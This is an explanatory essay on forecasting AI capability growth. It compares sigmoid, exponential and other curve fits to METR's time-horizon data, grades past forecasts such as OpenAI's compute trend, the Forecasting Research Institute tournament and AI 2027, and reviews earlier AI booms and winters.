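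Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measure errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. If a curve is 20% too low for every model, it misses GPT-2's two-second horizon by 0.4 seconds and the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model on the list, by 35 minutes. After squaring, the second error counts about 27 million times as much as the first, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two count equally.

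A fit to raw horizons can therefore miss the early models almost completely. A sigmoid with Ge and colleagues' inflection point, fitted to METR's published horizons, gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, although METR measured about five minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thousandth of a second or less. These misses amount to only a few minutes, so they add little to the total error.

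Fitting the logarithms makes more sense for this data because METR's uncertainty about a single model is roughly a factor of two in each direction, which is a few seconds for GPT-2 and hours for a recent model. Raw squared errors would be appropriate if METR's measurements were off by about the same number of minutes for every model. A forecaster who thinks the early models should have little influence, because the question is whether growth is slowing now, can drop them and still use logarithms. METR's fit to models since 2024 shows faster growth.

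### What a sigmoid predicts

When a sigmoid has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, its height is 1 − f times that of the exponential it resembled at the start, and its percentage growth rate is 1 − f times its initial value. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in measurements that may be off by a factor of two. At the inflection point, where f is one half, the curve is half as high as the exponential and its percentage growth rate has halved.

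A distant ceiling is almost impossible to estimate from the early part of a sigmoid curve, because doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection point by one doubling time of the early growth leaves that part nearly unchanged. METR gives this as a reason not to rely on sigmoid fits, since small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

If the inflection point has already passed, the prediction is much stronger, because the curve can at most double again. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. If the inflection point came between them, at about 100 minutes, the ceiling is a little over three hours.

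Later models have exceeded that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had added it to its results page in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's list of models ends with one from November. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval that starts at five hours. Astral Codex Ten ranked Ge and colleagues' paper first among premature predictions of a sigmoid.

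Ge and colleagues also suggest that growth might have become linear, with the horizon rising by a similar number of minutes each month. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rose by about 12 minutes a month. At that pace, the horizon would have been about 3.4 hours in February 2026, also below Claude Opus 4.6's interval.

None of this rules out a plateau at a higher level. An analyst who refits the sigmoid with the new models will get a later inflection point, and can repeat this after the next record.

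### Two technologies, each with its own sigmoid

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the base model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The inflection point is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth first came from larger models and more training data, until further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning then became the main source of growth, but it will level off too, and growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough.

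The paper also proves a simplified result about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and plateaus after the last inflection point. On the paper's interpretation, METR's forecast rests on an unstated assumption that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

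The data can't easily confirm how the model divides progress between base models and reasoning. The last non-reasoning model on Ge and colleagues' list came out in October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection point for base models. For nearly all later models, METR measured only the combined effect of the base model and reasoning. The horizons could have been much the same if base models had kept improving and reasoning had helped less.

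Ge and colleagues compared the three models' typical errors on the 15 AI models. Taking square roots of their figures gives about 5 minutes for the single sigmoid, 14 for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. The single sigmoid had an advantage because it was the only one fitted to minimise errors in minutes, and the two-part model had an advantage over the exponential because it has more parameters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that all the errors come from the data used for fitting, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. They aimed to show that forecasts of such growth are fragile.

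The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so AI models released before then provide little evidence for one over the other. Both forecasts were too low, which counts against METR's original trend as much as against the two-part model. Doubling o1's 39-minute time horizon every seven months gives 2.6 hours in February 2026, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

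### Four curves with different futures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, compares four possible shapes for the trend using METR's enlarged set. Its statistical model estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together. Unlike METR's method, it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The four shapes describe how ability changes over time, on a scale similar to the logarithm of the time horizon:

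- a straight line, which means a constant doubling time
- a quadratic, which means a doubling time that keeps getting shorter
- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-curve, in which ability eventually levels off.

All four fit the existing data about equally well, and their scores for predictive accuracy differ by no more than about six points. But they give very different forecasts for tasks that take people a month or 125 years. The 125-year figure is based on a threshold that AI Futures, a forecasting group, associates with automated coding.

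| Shape | One-month tasks (95% range) | 125-year tasks (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

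The gap between the dates forecast by the straight line and the quadratic grows from ten months at the one-month mark to two and a half years at the 125-year mark. There are about 10.6 doublings between those marks. Each takes a constant 4.3 months on the straight line, but an average of about 2.4 months on the quadratic.

A curve that looks straight over the existing record can soon move far from a straight line. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic that never departs from the best straight line by more than half a doubling during the record. That is about the normal scatter on METR's chart, so nobody would notice the bend. If the record covers two years, the quadratic and the line will differ by 3.5 doublings (about 11-fold) one year after it ends, and by 8.5 doublings (about 360-fold) after two years.

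Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid describes the horizon in minutes, so its percentage growth slows from the beginning. The S-curve in this analysis instead describes ability on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon first grows faster than exponentially and slows only later. Recent acceleration could therefore be the early part of a curve that later plateaus.

The post also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the model's initial assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

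A commenter from METR objected that the analysis left out models from 2019 to 2022, which some of the curves would fit badly. When the author added these models, the curves' scores still differed by at most about three points, but the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author thinks the older data has little value for forecasting.

The forecast date can depend as much on how success is defined as on which curve is used. At an 80% success rate, the straight line reaches month-long tasks in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but in October 2030 for tasks chosen at random. Randomly chosen tasks include some very hard ones, which pull the success rate down. People who work with METR disputed the size of this effect, and one of them had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

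The post acknowledges that all of its ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Its accuracy scores may also be a poor way to compare trends. Such scores usually come from leaving out one result at a time, which tests how well the curve predicts a result from a model whose other results are still in the data. A forecaster needs to know how well the curve predicts the results of models that don't exist yet.

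### Testing the curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to that test. The researchers fitted eight curves to early data and used them to predict how later models would perform, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months, a period they had chosen in advance.

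They ran the test on four measures, with data from 2023 onwards for most of them: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on an updated version of the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Overall, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

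A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so this result is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

The three positive results are also less general than they appear. They mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. That makes these fields good targets for reinforcement learning, and developers have tried to improve their models in them. Progress may not have sped up where success is harder to check.

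Epoch AI checked its results carefully, but the record is short. It prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or by filling in values between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. It also tested whether removing any single observation would change which curve performed best. Its predictions for METR's horizons began in January 2024, a little over two years before the report. That leaves room for only about four separate six-month periods, and for WeirdML there is room for two.

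The test is also limited because none of its eight candidates was a curve that levels off. The quadratic and the power law were constrained to bend only upwards. A curve made of two straight lines could have shown slower growth after the break, but in three cases it showed faster growth. This is good evidence that growth had not already slowed, but the test did not compare continued growth with a future plateau.

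Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models changed the trend in late 2024. Epoch AI found a jump and a steeper slope, while Ge and colleagues assume that the steep slope is the middle of a sigmoid. Epoch AI's dividing line is approximate because several changes arrived within a few months. Developers began using more computation to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them, and models began producing written reasoning before their answers. Because these changes overlapped, the cause of the break is harder to identify than its date.

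### How much depends on the latest model?

Claims of acceleration usually depend most on the newest point on a chart, which on METR's chart is also among the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

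In its March 2026 note, METR used the same model to test its own choices. Its standard curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, but models occasionally do. Those failures make the curve slope more gently, which raises the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the model's record had improved. Other reasonable curves gave results that varied by a factor of about 1.5.

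Uncertain task lengths may have a larger effect. METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be the ones whose lengths METR overestimated, and only the best models solve them. METR estimated the resulting bias by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes with all tasks and to 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. It had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, so errors in task length would make the end of the trend too steep.

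The effect on the doubling time is much smaller than the effect on the horizon. The next table shows the average pace from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about 630 days later, with GPT-4o's horizon held at 5 minutes.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Basis | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 hours | upper end of METR's interval | 65 days |
| 12 hours | METR's main estimate | 88 days |
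| 7 hours 11 minutes | private tasks only | 98 days |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | private tasks, corrected for noise | 105 days |
| 5 hours | lower end of METR's interval | 107 days |

GPT-4o's horizon could be as long as 10 minutes. Combining that value with the lowest one for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 128 days, still much shorter than 196 days. So uncertainty about the latest model can't by itself explain the faster pace since 2024, but it makes it very hard to tell whether growth sped up again in early 2026.

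*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later found a similar result. It allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would, however, shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could be wrong.

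### What the record rules out and what it leaves open

METR's measurements rule out both a ceiling of three or four hours on its tasks and growth by a fixed number of minutes each month. They are also hard to reconcile with a doubling time that has stayed at seven months since 2024, unless reasoning models brought a very large one-off gain. These conclusions apply to the kind of work METR tests and hold even for the lower estimates of recent time horizons.

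The record does not show whether the doubling time has been constant since 2024 or is still getting shorter, and it can't exclude a plateau above the longest horizons METR has measured. The most useful evidence would come from tasks that take people weeks, where the curves diverge. But METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and a working month is more than three doublings beyond that. Extending the range will be expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do a task that long.

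Until such measurements exist, forecasters have to supply the missing information themselves. One option is a prior, a judgement about how plausible each curve was before looking at the data. When the curves fit about equally well, the data barely changes those judgements. For example, someone who starts by giving equal weight to the straight line, the quadratic and the S-curve in the LessWrong analysis of METR's data will still see roughly a one in three chance that AI never reaches month-long tasks, while someone who starts by giving the S-curve a 5% chance will end up close to 5%.

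The other option is to explain why the pace changed. Suppose growth sped up because developers moved computation into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose from 1% to 50%, the compute it used could grow by 50 times the factor by which total training compute grew. After that, its share could at most double, so this source of extra growth would nearly run out, even if the trend had looked like a straight line until then. If growth sped up because models were accelerating the research that produces their successors, the same trend could get steeper.

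Researchers can test such explanations without waiting for month-long tasks. If training on automatically checkable work caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up less on work that computers can't easily check. Epoch AI's result on WeirdML fits the related idea that progress speeds up mainly under the conditions developers train for, but WeirdML is one benchmark with a short history. Epoch AI would like to repeat its test outside programming and mathematics, but few benchmarks there cover a wide enough range of models.

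## How have earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out?

When researchers test a method on old data, they already know what happened. Forecasts published in advance are a fairer test, but there are far fewer of them. Some extend a measured series, such as training compute, and anyone can check them against the next measurement. Others are judgements about when AI will match human abilities in general. Some of those have already proved too early, but nobody can yet say which of the rest are right.

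### Two extrapolations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI didn't predict how long this growth would last, but argued that while it did, people should prepare for systems far more capable than existing ones. Less than two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

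The trend broke down almost immediately. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute should have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which is about 8.5 doublings short. Later data put the long-run doubling time at about 5.6 months, which would still have meant a 46-fold increase. The overestimated growth rate therefore accounts for about 3.6 of the missing doublings. The other roughly five come from starting the projection at AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than most systems of its time.

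Growth then resumed, but over the eight years to May 2026, OpenAI's rate would have produced 28 doublings, compared with 17 at the long-run rate. The forecast would have been about 2,000 times too high, even though compute kept growing exponentially.

METR's March 2025 projection erred in the other direction. The next table starts from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, doubles it every seven months, and compares the results with METR's later measurements.

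| Model | Release | Projected horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ projected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 94 minutes | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87 minutes | 137 minutes | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | about 12 hours | 4.6 |

The last measurement comes from METR's enlarged task set, and the others come from its original tasks. On the seven-month trend, a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would have arrived in August 2026, about nine months after Opus 4.5's actual release, and one as good as Claude Opus 4.6 would have arrived in May 2027. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is nearly double the projection.

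A miss of this size is not extraordinary for such a short record. If the noise is half a doubling per half-year, the random-walk formula gives a 95% range of about 3.6-fold either way for a forecast 14 months ahead. METR's main estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is outside that range, but the estimate that excludes public tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is inside it. Extending the faster pace among 2024 models, one doubling every 143 days, would have given a forecast of 5.1 hours, which is closer but still too low. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted a year later was also too low.

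METR forecast that AI would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, so it is too early to judge that forecast. A working month is 3.8 doublings beyond the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. If that estimate is right, AI will reach month-long tasks before late 2028 unless the doubling time lengthens to more than about eight months. The doubling time averaged 3.3 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6.

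OpenAI and METR each estimated a doubling time from five or six years of data. The later doubling time was 1.6 times OpenAI's estimate in the first case and less than half of METR's in the second. Two cases are too few to establish a typical error, but they show that a forecast can be badly wrong even when the series keeps growing exponentially.

### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median if it combined several experts' opinions.

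The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. Predictions most often placed AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Most of these dated from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, a period of reduced funding and interest.

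They also checked a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the predictions poorly, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became known for another conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that they had apparently taken one column to identify predictions by experts. But the column identified predictions reached by appealing to expert authority rather than by using a model or argument, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

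Armstrong then compared the groups by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. He warned that the data were very sparse. The corrected data still show a preference for dates about 20 years away, at least among people close to the subject, but they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

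The 15 failures don't give a failure rate for these predictions. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, however carefully its author had reasoned, and the other 80 were still open.

People who publish predictions may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. His results suggest most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

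Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly because people learn good judgment from quick feedback, and nobody had received such feedback about human-level AI. They also argued that people predict the results of steady work much better than new ideas. Anyone who predicts a date for human-level AI from steady progress therefore also has to argue that no new ideas are required.

### Experts and superforecasters on benchmarks

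Benchmark forecasts can usually be checked within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

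| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress on all four than occurred. They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real figure, and experts' was 60 times.

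The tournament also produced some of the best evidence for trend extrapolation. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm. Most of the questions were not about AI, though, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so "no change" was often a good forecast too. The result is therefore weak evidence that a trend line would have predicted the mathematics scores.

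Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group with very different expectations. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Shortly after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the participants forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

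| Benchmark | Before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

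These forecasts were much better than the 2022 ones, but they covered only a year and started from o3's results. On FrontierMath, o3's score was already more than halfway from 2% to the median forecast. Progress was well ahead of the median on Cybench and OSWorld, and behind it on SWE-bench Verified. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was ambitious, because all the models Epoch AI had tested on it had together solved only 87% of the problems.

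People's accuracy in forecasting benchmarks had little relation to their views about the long run. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The institute plans to question a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress, which would show whether they learn from their forecasting errors.

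### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate coding and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. Because it attaches numbers to dates, its authors can calculate how fast the real world is moving relative to the story:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time the real world took to reach it

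A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was 2/6, or about 0.33.

The same ratio can be used to forecast later events. If the pace stays at 0.65, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication will happen after 21/0.65, or about 32, months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. The project expected growth in compute and staff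 to slow, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average gives 75% and the median is 84%. The preferred method averages within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. This is reasonable if the compute predictions tend to be right or wrong together, though it gives a category with one prediction as much weight as a category with seven.

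Individual grades can be just as sensitive. METR's 80% time horizon moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the scenario's pace, depending on which forecast it is compared with. The 0.66 figure uses a published curve that contained an error, and the 1.04 figure uses a central curve from the forecasting model as it stood at the time.

The grade for research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, is low partly because the forecast started from too high an estimate. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated the uplift at the start of 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the uplift it had thought already existed when it wrote the scenario. Extrapolating from the grade as if it measured only the speed of progress would therefore be misleading.

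In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, using 75% for its own projections. It had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including one that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The rise from 65% to 75% is therefore not good evidence that progress sped up.

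The authors also graded the events described in the scenario and judged that most of those for 2025 were on schedule. They had correctly expected personal-assistant agents to struggle to find users while coding agents took off. But they were grading their own predictions, which were often loosely worded, and they conceded that some had been easy. Their misses include predicting that the top company would lead by three to nine months; they now estimate its lead at no more than two months. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

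### Which way the errors went

In these records, measured capabilities often improved faster than people expected, while many broader changes came later than expected. The tournament's participants and METR both underestimated capabilities, and early predictions of human-level AI were decades too soon. One possible reason is that a benchmark tests a few abilities at a time, whereas a milestone such as automating a whole profession can't be reached until AI has every ability it requires.

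Whether progress was faster than expected also depends on which forecast it is compared with. METR's measurements were far ahead of its own trend line, but level with or behind *AI 2027*, which predicted that growth would speed up.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern either. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* was also slightly low, predicting $18 billion for the leading company, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the growth of public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

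An older scenario had similarly mixed results. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked with him on *AI 2027*, the scenario was right about nearly everything. It predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the US would limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

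A forecast can get the trends in inputs right and still make a large error. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast advanced AI by estimating how much training compute it would need and when developers could afford it. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later assessment that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives about a fourfold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Her estimate came mainly from one paper on how little compute developers needed to match AlexNet, which was an easy target by then, and algorithms were improving much faster on harder ones.

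### How many separate surprises were there?

Counting resolved forecasts exaggerates how much evidence they contain. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Those odds would show that the forecasts were very poor. But if a single advance could produce all four outcomes, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. In that case, the four outcomes together would count against the forecasters no more than one bad miss would.

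For the more recent forecasts, reasoning models are the obvious candidate for such an advance. The announcement of o3 alone raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified by 17 percentage points and on FrontierMath by 22. A forecaster's success on both benchmarks would therefore have depended on whether they had foreseen reasoning models, whatever their skill in other respects. The same advance affected METR's projection, since every model in the table above is a reasoning model.

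Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one general ability. Forecasters' errors may be less correlated than the scores, since the median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. If the correlation between errors were 0.5, the five benchmarks would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent tests (5/(1 + 4 × 0.5)).

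The AI Futures Project faces the same problem when it combines methods. Kokotajlo was struck that projections from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for automated coding, and that scaling the *AI 2027* timeline by the pace of progress so far did too. But the project calculates that pace partly by grading the same three quantities, or closely related ones. It also acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

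Questions that depend on different causes will provide more independent tests. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes American spending on computer research and the share of people in rich countries in the labour force. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

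## What do past booms and winters say about claims of hype?

Sceptics often argue that the present enthusiasm for AI will end the way earlier enthusiasm did. Twice in the twentieth century, researchers promised far more than they delivered and funding collapsed. The usual dates for these AI winters are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000.

### The first boom and bust

Machine translation was one of the first parts of AI to attract large sums of money and then lose them. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. For about a decade afterwards, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating foreign scientific papers. The agencies wanted translations that readers couldn't tell from an American scientist's writing.

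In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories to advise the three agencies. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of doing so. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed editors to correct its output, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than human translation. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration alongside recent output. The older sentences were easier to read because the demonstration had used simple, selected text.

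Pierce's committee wanted research on language and computers to continue, and he suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it. But the government stopped most of its funding for machine translation after spending about $20 million. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions had projects in the field. Some work continued at Wayne State University, according to *ALPAC report*, a history of the episode by the translation company Pangeanic.

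In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the council in 1973, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. Lighthill found that programs coped only when their designers had supplied a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s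 and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in his review of the survey that Lighthill had listed many researchers but cited none of their papers. He also argued that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The survey still damaged the field. An overview of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which combines the survey with other scientists' comments, describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

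American funders also lost patience. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues for promising DARPA too much, and said they felt that each new proposal had to promise more than the last.

### The boom in expert systems

The next boom relied on expert systems, the kind of program Lighthill had found most successful. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules and applies them to new cases. One called XCON, which worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders, saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Some bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language most American AI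 researchers used.

Governments also invested in AI. In 1982 Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate languages. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, and the US with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over a decade.

The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software well enough. Expert systems were expensive to update and made absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. The Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Japan's project produced working prototypes but never achieved the conversation and translation it had promised.

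### Why a third winter might follow

Robin Hanson takes the outside view, judging a case by what happened in similar cases rather than by its own details. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that, seen this way, the current AI boom looks no different from earlier ones. He also pointed out that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so he expected plenty of warning before human-level AI, which he thought was at least a century away. On this view, researchers can make real progress in every boom and still be far from human-level AI.

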